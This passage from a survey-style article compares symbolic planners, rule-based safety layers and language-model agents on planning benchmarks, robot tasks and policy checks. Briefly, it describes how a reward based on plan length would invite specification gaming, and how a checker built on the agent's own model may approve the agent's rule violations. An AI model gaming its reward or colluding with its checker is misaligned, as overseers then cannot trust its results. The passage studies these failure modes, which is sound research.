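The early rate doesn't really measure recovery either. The context had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so it lasted two steps on average, and the 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. This would explain why the agent without a safety mechanism had nearly the same early and late rates. Tomashevskiy notes that further changes can fall within these 1,000-step windows. The paper gives no reward figures, so readers can't tell how much driving performance the agents lost in achieving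 the lower rates.

The evidence for these three methods comes from one author's simulations. Coursey and colleagues' benchmark is independent but tests none of them. The most believable and least surprising finding is that a safety layer that takes current conditions into account outperforms one that ignores them. There is much less evidence that forecasting those conditions improves performance much further.

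The three methods also adjust only the numbers in constraints that someone has already written, such as the size of a minimum gap. If aisle 4 becomes staff-only, someone still has to add that constraint for the robot.

### Giving a planner a new rule

This is easy with a symbolic planner. The driving action for the warehouse could look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - place)
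  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from) (permitted ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?r ?to) (not (at ?r ?from))))
```

To close aisle 4, the manager deletes the fact that it is permitted. The next plan avoids the aisle without any retraining, and if no permitted route exists, a planner that searches exhaustively can prove it. Restoring the fact reopens the aisle immediately. A learned policy can adapt to such changes almost as well if its input includes the zone map and it was trained on enough different maps, but it is not guaranteed to follow the restrictions on an unfamiliar map.

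The slippery floor is the reverse case. The PDDL file doesn't model friction, so the planner keeps producing the same plans, while a learning agent would at least detect the skids. Explicit rules therefore make it easier to change what is permitted, but they don't help an agent detect that the effects of its actions have changed.

Even a simple rule change creates cases that a list of permitted places doesn't cover. For example, the robot may be in aisle 4 when the aisle closes, or a supervisor may grant an exception. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language for such cases. It is "deontic" because it deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" because a stronger rule can override a conclusion. A general rule might forbid robots in aisle 4, a higher-ranked rule might permit entry with a supervisor's approval, and another might require a robot that is there without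 permission to leave by the nearest exit.

### The Legislated Planner

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) puts this logic inside a robot's planner. The planner grows a tree of possible action sequences by random sampling, and a learned world model predicts the result of each action. Probes read legally relevant facts, such as an object's position, from the model's internal state. The logic then determines what the law forbids, and the planner cuts off every branch that begins with an action predicted to be illegal. It picks the remaining branch with the lowest cost. The planner can miss a legal route because the tree contains only the sequences it sampled.

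*Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), a summary by the developers at Cognizant AI Lab, describes a simulated test in which a robot arm had to push a cube across a three-by-three grid to a target. The law forbade entering the centre cell, and a yellow sign required the arm to bring the cube to a checkpoint first. If the cube arrived there without a violation, the sign turned green and the centre became legal. If the cube had already been in the centre illegally, the sign turned red and the arm had to stop.

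The arm obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 trials, about 5.9 times as often as an arm without the legal layer, which implies that the latter obeyed it in about 11%. When the arm had the opportunity to enter the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions while entry was forbidden and 53.5% while it was permitted, so it was clearly responding to the law and not just avoiding the cell. But with five such decisions in a trial while entry is forbidden, a 7.4% error rate gives a 32% chance of at least one illegal entry.

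Cognizant AI Lab also introduced a new rule partway through the trials, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. When the rule took effect, the cube was in the centre in 152 trials, and in 112 of these it had previously been allowed there. The arm moved the cube to a legal cell by the next time step in 114 of the 152 trials (75%). The rule had not been used in training, and no retrained policy could match this level of compliance in one step.

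The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about 12.5 seconds to plan each action. The system logged the rule, the facts and the verdict for every judgment, so an investigator can tell whether a violation came from perception, the reasoning or the planner.

The developers trace the failures to two gaps, one of which is between the predicted facts and the real ones. If the world model predicts that a push will leave the cube just outside the centre, but the cube slides in, the push breaks the constraint even though the logic was applied correctly to the prediction. A warehouse robot with a world model learned on dry floors would make the same mistake on a wet floor at the edge of aisle 4.

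The other gap is between a legal verdict and a physical limit. "Keep out of aisle 4" doesn't specify whether a robot may stand outside the line and reach across it, or how far from the line it must start to brake. Someone has to translate the verdict into coordinates and speeds, and the robot can break the law even when its planner obeys those numbers exactly. Better logic doesn't close either gap, and both would probably be wider in a real building.

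### When two rules conflict

A planner that removes every illegal action has no options left when all the available actions are illegal. Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced for self-driving cars in 2019, are meant for this situation. Three of those colleagues, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, returned to the framework in 2026.

In a rulebook, each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events. The number is zero if the course of events satisfies the rule, and it increases with the seriousness of the violation. The designer also ranks the rules. A course of events x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more seriously than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less seriously.

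In the earlier example, a person steps out 3 metres in front of the robot on a wet floor. If the robot brakes in a straight line, it hits them at 1 metre a second. If it swerves into aisle 4, it misses them but spends 30 seconds in a forbidden zone before it can turn round.

| | Impact speed | Time in forbidden zone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 m/s | 0 s | 20 |
| Swerve | 0 m/s | 30 s | 30 |

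With a weighted sum that counts 20 penalty points for each metre per second of impact speed and 1 for each second in the zone, the robot brakes and hits the person. If the detour took only 10 seconds, the same weights would make it swerve. A designer can raise the weight on impact, but with any finite weight the robot will still hit the person if the detour is long enough. If a rulebook ranks the rule about people above the rule about zones, the robot swerves however long the detour takes.

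Rulebooks also make it easier to add rules. A new term in a weighted sum can upset the balance among the others, whereas a new rule only needs a place in the ranking. The designer can even leave two rules unranked, such as the one about zones and one about dropping parcels. If one option breaks only the first and another only the second, neither counts as better, and the robot may take either.

Strict ranking can require a serious violation of a lower-ranked rule for a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one. If a manoeuvre reduced the impact speed from 1 metre a second to 0.99 but kept the robot in the forbidden aisle for an hour, the robot would have to choose it. The problem is worse with probabilities. Driving always carries some risk of hitting someone, so if a rule against that risk ranked above delivery and counted even tiny risks, the robot would stay at its dock. Designers can avoid this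 by treating options as equal when they differ by less than some threshold, but setting the threshold again requires a judgment about how much safety is worth.

A rulebook also ranks only the outcomes that the robot predicts. If the robot wrongly treats the floor as dry, it calculates that it can stop within 2 metres. It predicts that braking will break no rule and that swerving will break one, so it brakes and hits the person at 1 metre a second.

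## Comparisons on formal planning problems

A symbolic planner follows a new rule immediately, but someone must first write the rule in PDDL. A language model accepts instructions in plain English, so it would be more convenient if people could trust its plans. Formal planning problems allow a direct comparison because a program can check either planner's plans against the stated preconditions and effects.

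### The claim that language models can't plan

Early tests of planning in language models mostly used common-sense tasks. These give only weak evidence of planning, since a model that lists the steps for making tea may have planned them or may just remember a recipe. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) proposed using the kinds of problems found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for symbolic planners. One example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. The best language models at the time did poorly at generating plans.

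Follow-up studies found that language models' plans often looked plausible but failed when a program checked them, especially after researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, whereas criticism from a reliable outside checker improved them. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a position paper that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They proposed having a language model suggest plans and sound external verifiers decide which to accept.

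### A test on 360 new problems

The general claim no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) compared seven language models with three symbolic planners on eight domains from the 2023 competition. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each domain so that no model could have seen the answers in training. These problems were much harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones had up to 477 blocks and could take more than 1,000 steps.

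Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. A problem counted as solved if VAL, a standard program for checking plans, accepted the plan, regardless of its length.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and the other two, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205, its predecessor GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

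Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This does not affect a symbolic planner, which treats names only as labels, but it removes hints that a language model could use, such as the word "truck".

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
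| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
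| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini and Scorpion Maidu solved roughly the same number of problems in total, but their results differ widely by domain. Gemini solved every Spanner problem but only about half as many Rovers problems as Scorpion Maidu. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. The ranking therefore depends on which domains are included. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Running all three planners on every problem would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain.

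Each model had only one attempt, so chance also affects the results. Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with real ones, which is hard to explain except as luck. Gemini's lead of 11 problems over the planner is therefore weak evidence that it is better, although the table as a whole is strong evidence that Gemini can plan.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems it had memorised. It never identified the other four domains. But the random names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group of four domains, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

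Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found for the lift, whereas earlier models struggled with short plans. If mistakes are independent and the model doesn't correct them, it must make fewer than about one mistake in 2,500 steps to have a 50% chance of writing a 1,729-step plan correctly.

The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a problem within seconds, while the language models need clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, takes up more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A warehouse operator that already has a correct PDDL file has little reason to pay for a language model instead of using a planner.

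### What coverage hides

Corrêa and colleagues measure coverage, the number of problems for which a system finds a valid plan. Coverage does not distinguish between returning no plan and returning an invalid one. Two systems that each solve 90 of 100 problems have the same coverage, even if the first runs out of time on the remaining ten and the second returns invalid plans for them. In a warehouse, the first system would leave the robot at its dock, while the second may send it to put down a parcel it has not picked up.

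*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four older language models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) on 50 tasks described in plain English and counted each kind of failure separately. Every answer was checked against a PDDL model that the language models had no access to. With the best prompt, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. Of all the failed plans for solvable tasks, 89% contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

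The other ten tasks were impossible. In one, for example, the destination city had lost its only truck. The models could declare a task unsolvable, but did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at these ten (8.9%), so an operator would rarely be warned that a request can't be met. The models wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts.

These four models don't reason at length before answering, and newer ones may do better. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in an earlier study. There is some evidence that this weakness is separate from the others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave small open models, of up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about planning problems. The answers fitted best with a statistical model in which success requires two abilities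 at once:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ turns each difference into a probability. The first ability covers local questions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second covers questions about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions can bring about a given fact. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%, and raising the first to 0.99 increases that chance only to about 20%. Nobody has shown that the same split exists in frontier models.

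Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the models act step by step in a simulator, where an impossible action ended the episode. The best result fell from 31 tasks to 16, even though an agent could have written the same plan as before and then carried it out. The agents could check the current state at any time and were told to do so when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second copy of the model to review each action didn't help, because it had the same history and couldn't check the state itself.

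### Soundness, completeness and optimality

A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, but may fail to find a valid one. A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. An optimal planner returns a plan that minimizes a given measure, which in simple problems is the plan's length. A planner can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a planner that never returns a plan is sound but not complete.

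A search that eventually tries every reachable state is complete, and if it exhausts those states without reaching the goal, it has proved that no plan exists. In practice it may run out of time or memory first, which is why even Scorpion Maidu left 126 problems unsolved. A language model on its own is neither sound nor complete, since it can return an invalid plan or fail to find a plan that exists.

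An external validator restores soundness. If VAL checks every plan and discards the invalid ones, nothing invalid reaches the robot, however bad the language model is. But VAL can't supply a plan that the model never proposes. If each attempt has an independent probability q of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q = 0.5, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. This falls to about 10% with q = 0.02 and to zero with q = 0. A long run of rejected plans can't show whether the problem has no solution or the model isn't good enough to find one.

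In *SafeGen-LLM*, for example, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with a system that detects errors in a plan and asks for a new one. The model still solved only 25% of the problems, and none in two of the four domains. In the other two, the system raised its success rate from 2% to 50%. Five independent attempts would have achieved much less, so the error messages must have helped. After training on planning problems, the same model with the same checks solved 97.5%.

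Planners solve fewer problems when they must find optimal plans. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, ran the planner Fast Downward with two kinds of search on seven domains. A greedy search, which stops at the first plan it finds, solved 88% of the problems on average, while a search for an optimal plan solved 46%. PlanGPT, a small language model with a separately trained copy for each domain, solved 79%, with no guarantee that its plans were valid or optimal.

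Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether plans were valid, and they write that symbolic planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. If A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to add D to the top of that tower, two actions are enough: picking up D and putting it on A. Gemini's method takes ten. The extra actions also add risk for a robot that has a limited battery or might drop something each time it lifts.

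### GPT-5.2 against two planners

Fan and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with two symbolic planners on 48 Blocksworld problems and 48 problems from Grippers, in which robots with two grippers carry objects between rooms.

| | Blocksworld | Grippers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 48 | 96 of 96 |
| OPTIC | 22 | 31 | 53 of 96 |
| Fast Downward | 13 | 7 | 20 of 96 |

The test favoured GPT-5.2, which may partly explain why its win looks much clearer than Gemini's. The time limit was 300 seconds, a sixth of what Corrêa and colleagues allowed. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds per problem on average, running on a provider's hardware. Fan and colleagues also chose problems complex enough to strain the planners, so the scores don't measure how often planners fail on ordinary problems. The choice of search also matters, since Abdelkader and colleagues' greedy search solved nearly twice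 as many problems as their optimal search with the same planner.

Some of the failed runs might not have succeeded even with more time. OPTIC averaged 101 seconds in Blocksworld, but if its 26 failures had run for the full 300 seconds each, they alone would have brought the average above 160. Either some runs stopped early, perhaps because they ran out of memory, or the average excludes the failures.

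Fan and colleagues don't say whether this comparison included safety constraints, but their other experiments did. They added rules such as never overloading a ferry and used OPTIC to generate plans that obeyed them. They then trained small language models, first to imitate those plans and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several plans for each problem, VAL checked them, and training reinforced the plans that scored above the group's average. A plan that broke a safety rule always scored lower than one that merely attempted an impossible action.

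A plan that broke a rule or attempted an impossible action earned partial credit equal to the number of its first invalid step divided by the length of a known correct plan. Dividing by the plan's own length would have encouraged specification gaming, because a two-step plan that failed at its second step would have earned the maximum partial credit. When the known correct plan had 20 steps, dividing by that length gave such a plan only a tenth of the maximum.

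After this training, Qwen3-14B solved 88% to 100% of the 50 test problems in each domain and broke safety rules in at most 2%. This is a large improvement, but the test problems came from the same four domains as the training problems. Also, even where the model had no violations in 50 problems, its true violation rate could still be about 6%.

### Language models that write the PDDL

The two approaches can also be combined, with a language model translating a plain-English description into PDDL and a symbolic planner solving the result. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. One language model drafts the PDDL files, a planner tries to solve them, and further calls to the model repair the files using error messages from the planner and a validator. A last call translates the plan back into English.

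La Malfa and colleagues later added results in which GPT-5.4 solved an average of 28% of the problems from four PlanBench domains by itself and 97.5% with a planner. The planner made almost no difference for Gemini-3-flash because the model already solved about 98% by itself.

GPT-5.4's low score without a planner is puzzling, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same domains. The setup may have given GPT-5.4 little chance to reason before answering. If so, the large gain shows how much a planner helps a model that answers quickly rather than what GPT-5.4 can do at its best.

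Using PDDL didn't help on every task. On planning appointments, meetings and trips, where the main difficulty is satisfying all the constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions, it changed both models' scores by at most four points. On hard Sokoban problems, it lowered Gemini-3-flash's success rate from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini-2.5-flash's from 78% to 20%. Translating a problem into PDDL can evidently make a model fail where it would have succeeded by solving the problem directly.

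The scoring was also less reliable than VAL. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, and when it judged the same results three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 points. This variation is too small to account for a 70-point gain, but it makes differences of two or three points meaningless.

The main risk is that the PDDL misstates the task, so the planner returns a plan that is provably valid for the wrong problem. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 106 problems in four domains. Its system also writes and repairs PDDL, but the researchers ran each final plan in a separate simulator that contained the true rules. The descriptions named the available actions but not their preconditions or effects, so the language model had to infer these.

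| Result | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Gemma 4 31b |
|---|---|---|
| Plan works in the simulator | 95 | 65 |
| Planner finds a plan, but it fails in the simulator | 9 | 31 |
| PDDL is valid, but the planner finds no plan | 2 | 2 |
| PDDL has errors that stop the planner | 0 | 8 |

Of the plans the planner returned, 9% failed with DeepSeek and 32% with Gemma. One or two of DeepSeek's nine failures may have come from converting the plans into the simulator's format. A language model also did this conversion, and it ruined about 2% of plans known to be correct.

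A typical mistake occurred in a task with coloured rings stacked on pegs. The description didn't mention that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it, and the models often left this rule out of the PDDL. The planner then produced plans that pulled rings from the bottom of a stack. VAL can't catch this mistake because it checks the plan against the same faulty PDDL.

Laule and colleagues therefore used another call to the language model to compare each plan with the original description, without showing it the PDDL. With DeepSeek, this review cut the number of plans that failed in the simulator from 28 to 9. The review depends on the model's ability to spot errors, though, and Gemma often overlooked them.

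Planning directly can work better than writing PDDL. DeepSeek solved 79 of the 106 problems by reasoning its way to a plan, compared with 48 and 37 for two older systems that write PDDL. But direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, whereas Laule and colleagues' system solved even the largest one. According to *TESS* (2026), most methods of this kind still struggle with large numbers of objects.

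A warehouse manager might ask the system to keep the emergency exit clear. If the language model translates this as a rule that no robot may stop there, the planner and VAL will both accept a plan that leaves a pallet in front of the exit. To catch the error, someone who knows what the manager meant has to read the PDDL or test the plan against an independent model of the building.

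## Comparisons in action: robots, repeated runs and rule checks

In the tests on formal planning problems, a plan counted as a success once a program had checked it. Robots and software agents also have to carry out their plans, and a robot's gripper can slip or a software agent's tools can fail. Comparisons of agents in action therefore measure planning and execution together, and telling which one went wrong takes some care.

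### A robot and a tower of blocks

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of robot controller on the Towers of Hanoi. A simulated robot arm had to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right, moving one block at a time and never placing a larger block on a smaller one. This takes at least seven moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four.

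One controller was π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a large neural network that turns camera images and an English instruction directly into movements. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. One version received the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received a correct plan one step at a time, getting each new step only after completing the previous one.

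The other controller was neuro-symbolic. It learned from 50 demonstrations of the arm picking up one block and putting it down, each labeled with the situation before and after. A solver worked out PDDL actions that fit the labels, so nobody had to write the puzzle's rules by hand. During a game, an object detector found the blocks in the camera images, a symbolic planner found a sequence of moves, and small networks carried out each move.

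This controller learned its movements by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and π0 also learned the task from demonstrations. The experiment is therefore evidence about the value of a symbolic planner, not about whether reinforcement learning produces more reliable agents.

The table gives the success rates, with the rates predicted from compounding errors alone in brackets. Each prediction is the single-move success rate raised to the power of 7 or 15.

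| Controller | Single move | Three blocks | Four blocks | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic | 99% | 95% (93%) | 78% (86%) | 0.85 MJ |
| π0, one command | 87% | 34% (38%) | 0% (12%) | 68.5 MJ |
| π0, step by step | 60% | 0% (3%) | 0% (under 0.1%) | 64.9 MJ |

Duggan and colleagues report averages over 50 episodes, but 95%, 99% and 87% of 50 are not whole numbers, so some of the figures must come from a different number of runs or another way of averaging. Fine-tuning π0 took about 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic controller, a gap too large for such details to matter. It also took about 40 hours, compared with 34 minutes for the controller on the same graphics card.

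### What the errors add up to

With three blocks, the predictions are close to the results. A 12-point lead on a single move grew to 61 points over seven moves, so the neuro-symbolic controller could have won this round by being more accurate on each move, without planning any better. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements, such as repeatedly missing a grasp, rather than to choosing the wrong order of moves.

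The match for π0 is partly a coincidence, though. With a constant 13% risk of failure per move, the average game would get through about 60% of the task. The actual average was 50%, because many games ended after the second move, while most of those that got further finished. The risk was evidently concentrated near that point, so the formula gives the right total but not the right pattern of failures.

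With four blocks, compounding errors no longer explain π0's result. An agent with a 12% chance of success would fail all 50 games in only about one of 750 such tests. Neither version of π0 had seen a four-block game in training, and both appeared to replay the three-block routine. That routine starts by moving the smallest block to the right-hand platform, but with four blocks the smallest block has to go to the middle first. The neuro-symbolic controller's planner instead worked out a new sequence from the same actions. Its 78% success rate is below the predicted 86%, but with 50 games the difference could be chance.

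The step-by-step version failed in the most informative way. It was given the right plan, including the instruction to put the first block in the middle, but still carried the block to the right. It completed that step only when it happened to drop the block on the way. Adding a symbolic planner to a learned policy therefore does not by itself make the policy reliable, because the policy may not follow the plan.

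This result also conflicts with what π0's developers found when they introduced the model, which was that breaking long tasks into shorter commands improved its performance. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the variety of commands in their data may have made the movements less precise, whereas the single-command version partly memorised the whole game. They did not test this explanation.

### How fair the comparison was

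π0 had the advantage of being trained on six times as many demonstrations and on complete games. But the neuro-symbolic controller benefited from labels that showed which moves can follow which, while π0 had to infer this from the movements. Duggan and colleagues also kept a default setting in π0's training software that was meant for a different kind of movement data, but they report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

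A more important limitation is the choice of task. The Towers of Hanoi has a few solid objects, exact rules and a state that the cameras can see, which is close to ideal for a symbolic planner. Folding a towel has none of these advantages, and the state of a half-folded towel is much harder to write down. Duggan and colleagues, who presented the experiment at a robotics conference in 2026, also tested only one vision-language-action model, first released in 2024. They cite another evaluation in which training on many tasks made robot policies more robust and quicker to learn new tasks, but a test on a single puzzle does not measure these benefits in a general-purpose model.

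Duggan and colleagues also asked three models to write plans from a picture of the starting position, a picture of the goal and the rules. GPT-5 produced valid plans in 84% of 50 cases, all as short as possible. The other two, much smaller open models, produced none. If the neuro-symbolic controller had followed GPT-5's plans, and planning and execution errors were independent, the arm would have finished about 80% of three-block games (0.84 × 0.95). That is below the controller's 95% but far above π0's 34%, so most of π0's deficit came from execution. A validator could also have rejected the invalid plans before the arm moved, as in the tests on formal problems.

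A study that directly compares a reinforcement-learning agent with a language-model agent would need to give both the same game or control task, with the same observations and actions. It would also need to report how much each had practised.

### The same task five times

Duggan and colleagues ran each task many times, but benchmarks for language-model agents usually report a single run. Rabanser and colleagues, whose four dimensions of reliability appeared at the start, ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for simulated airline customers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser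 and colleagues used the remaining 26.

Their overall score for outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is again the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row, which matters to anyone who runs the same job every day.

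Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but in five runs it will sometimes succeed or fail every time by luck, and its average score is 0.2. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every task should score 0.36 but averages 0.49. More runs would shrink this bias.

Even so, outcome consistency was low for all the models. Where the models allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random sampling of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the number of other requests on the server. A tiny numerical difference can change one word, and the agent then takes a different path. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar types of action but in a different order. Their use of time and computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

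Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The parts of the profile moved at different speeds:

- **Calibration** improved clearly in recent models, so their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Their ability to tell which particular tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
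- **Robustness** to faulty tools and changed data formats was already high for most models. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still caused failures, to a degree that varied a lot between models.
- **Rule violations** became much rarer in the newest models. The most common type was a wrong charge or refund.

Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

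These trends rest on two benchmarks, with only one surrounding program tested on each. A language model judged the violations, so its mistakes affect the counts. τ-bench also contained faulty tasks. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves it with justified confidence looks overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration for almost every agent.

The consistency formula can also be applied to Duggan and colleagues' robots, since each run began from nearly the same starting position. With three blocks, the neuro-symbolic controller scores 0.81 and the single-command version of π0 scores 0.10. With four blocks, the neuro-symbolic controller's score drops to 0.31. A fuller profile is harder to transfer because each measure would need an equivalent that suits the agent. For example, a planner that takes PDDL input has no instructions to reword.

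A profile like this also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability applies only to the tested configuration. A new model, prompt or tool can invalidate it, and operators often change all three.

### Rules in code instead of in the prompt

Fewer violations may not be enough for a company that can't afford a single wrong payment or leaked medical record. Such a company usually puts its rules in the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow them. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied the alternative of writing the rules into the tools themselves. For an airline agent, the code might look like this:

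```
def cancel_ticket(user, ticket):
    if ticket.user != user:
        return error("This ticket belongs to another customer.")
    if ticket.flown:
        return error("This flight has already been flown.")
    ...
```

The tool will not cancel a flight that has already taken place, whatever the model writes. In the warehouse, the command that sends a robot to an aisle could reject any aisle that isn't on the permitted list. These checks resemble a shield, but most of them examine only the current action and don't compute whether the agent will have permitted actions to take afterwards.

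A rule has to be precise before anyone can turn it into code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of language-model agents and found that 61% contained no rules and 24% contained only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. They then examined three sets of precise rules, for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. Symbolic checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). All but five of those 93 needed only simple methods, such as checking a tool's inputs or asking the user to confirm.

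Code can't easily check whether an agent keeps a neutral tone, invents facts, follows a conversational procedure in the right order or uses common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking. A designer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would turn away customers who ask for their money back without using that word.

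The 74% depends on the choice of rules. The medical records benchmark had no rules of its own, so a language model generated them. Only 34 of its 57 requirements were enforceable, compared with 59 of 69 in the other two sets combined. Real hospital rules could be easier or harder to enforce.

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks:

| Test | Model | Runs with violations, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
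|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

There were no violations with the checks, but this was guaranteed because the experiment counted only violations of rules that the checks enforce. The violation rates without checks may be somewhat too high, since a run also counted as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply information that a check needed, such as the customer's identity.

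More surprisingly, task success didn't fall. The gains for the in-car assistant and medical records are statistically significant, but the airline gain is not. With GPT-5, the airline gain is one extra task out of 50. Hong and colleagues think the error messages explain the improvement. An agent that tries to cancel the wrong ticket learns why the attempt failed and can look for a permitted alternative. Without the check, it would finish the task wrongly.

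### Checkers that learn

For rules that code can't express, a developer can use a second neural network as a checker. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained one for robot plans. A language model classifies a plan as following or breaking a rule written in English, and generates an explanation. A small network, trained on examples labelled by a formal verification program, then estimates how likely the classification is to be correct. The system was over 90% accurate in four areas, including driving and indoor navigation.

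That is useful but much weaker than a guarantee. Suppose 5 plans in 100 break a rule, and the checker correctly classifies 90% of the plans that break a rule and 90% of those that don't. It will miss one bad plan in ten, and about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

Using a second copy of the agent's own model as the checker is riskier still. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A checker that misreads a rule in the same way as the agent will approve the violations it should catch. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of violations, multiplying the two rates to conclude that violations get through in 1% of tasks is valid only if the failures are independent.

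### Soteria: checking the whole plan

A check on single actions can stop an agent too late. Suppose an airline agent books a customer a new flight and then finds that it is not allowed to cancel the old one. The check handled each action correctly, but the customer now has two tickets. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by verifying a complete plan before the agent calls any tool.

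The setup starts with the company's written policy. A language model translates it into logical formulas, and people check and correct them, which took a few hours for each set of rules. The rule that an agent must confirm that no flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation becomes

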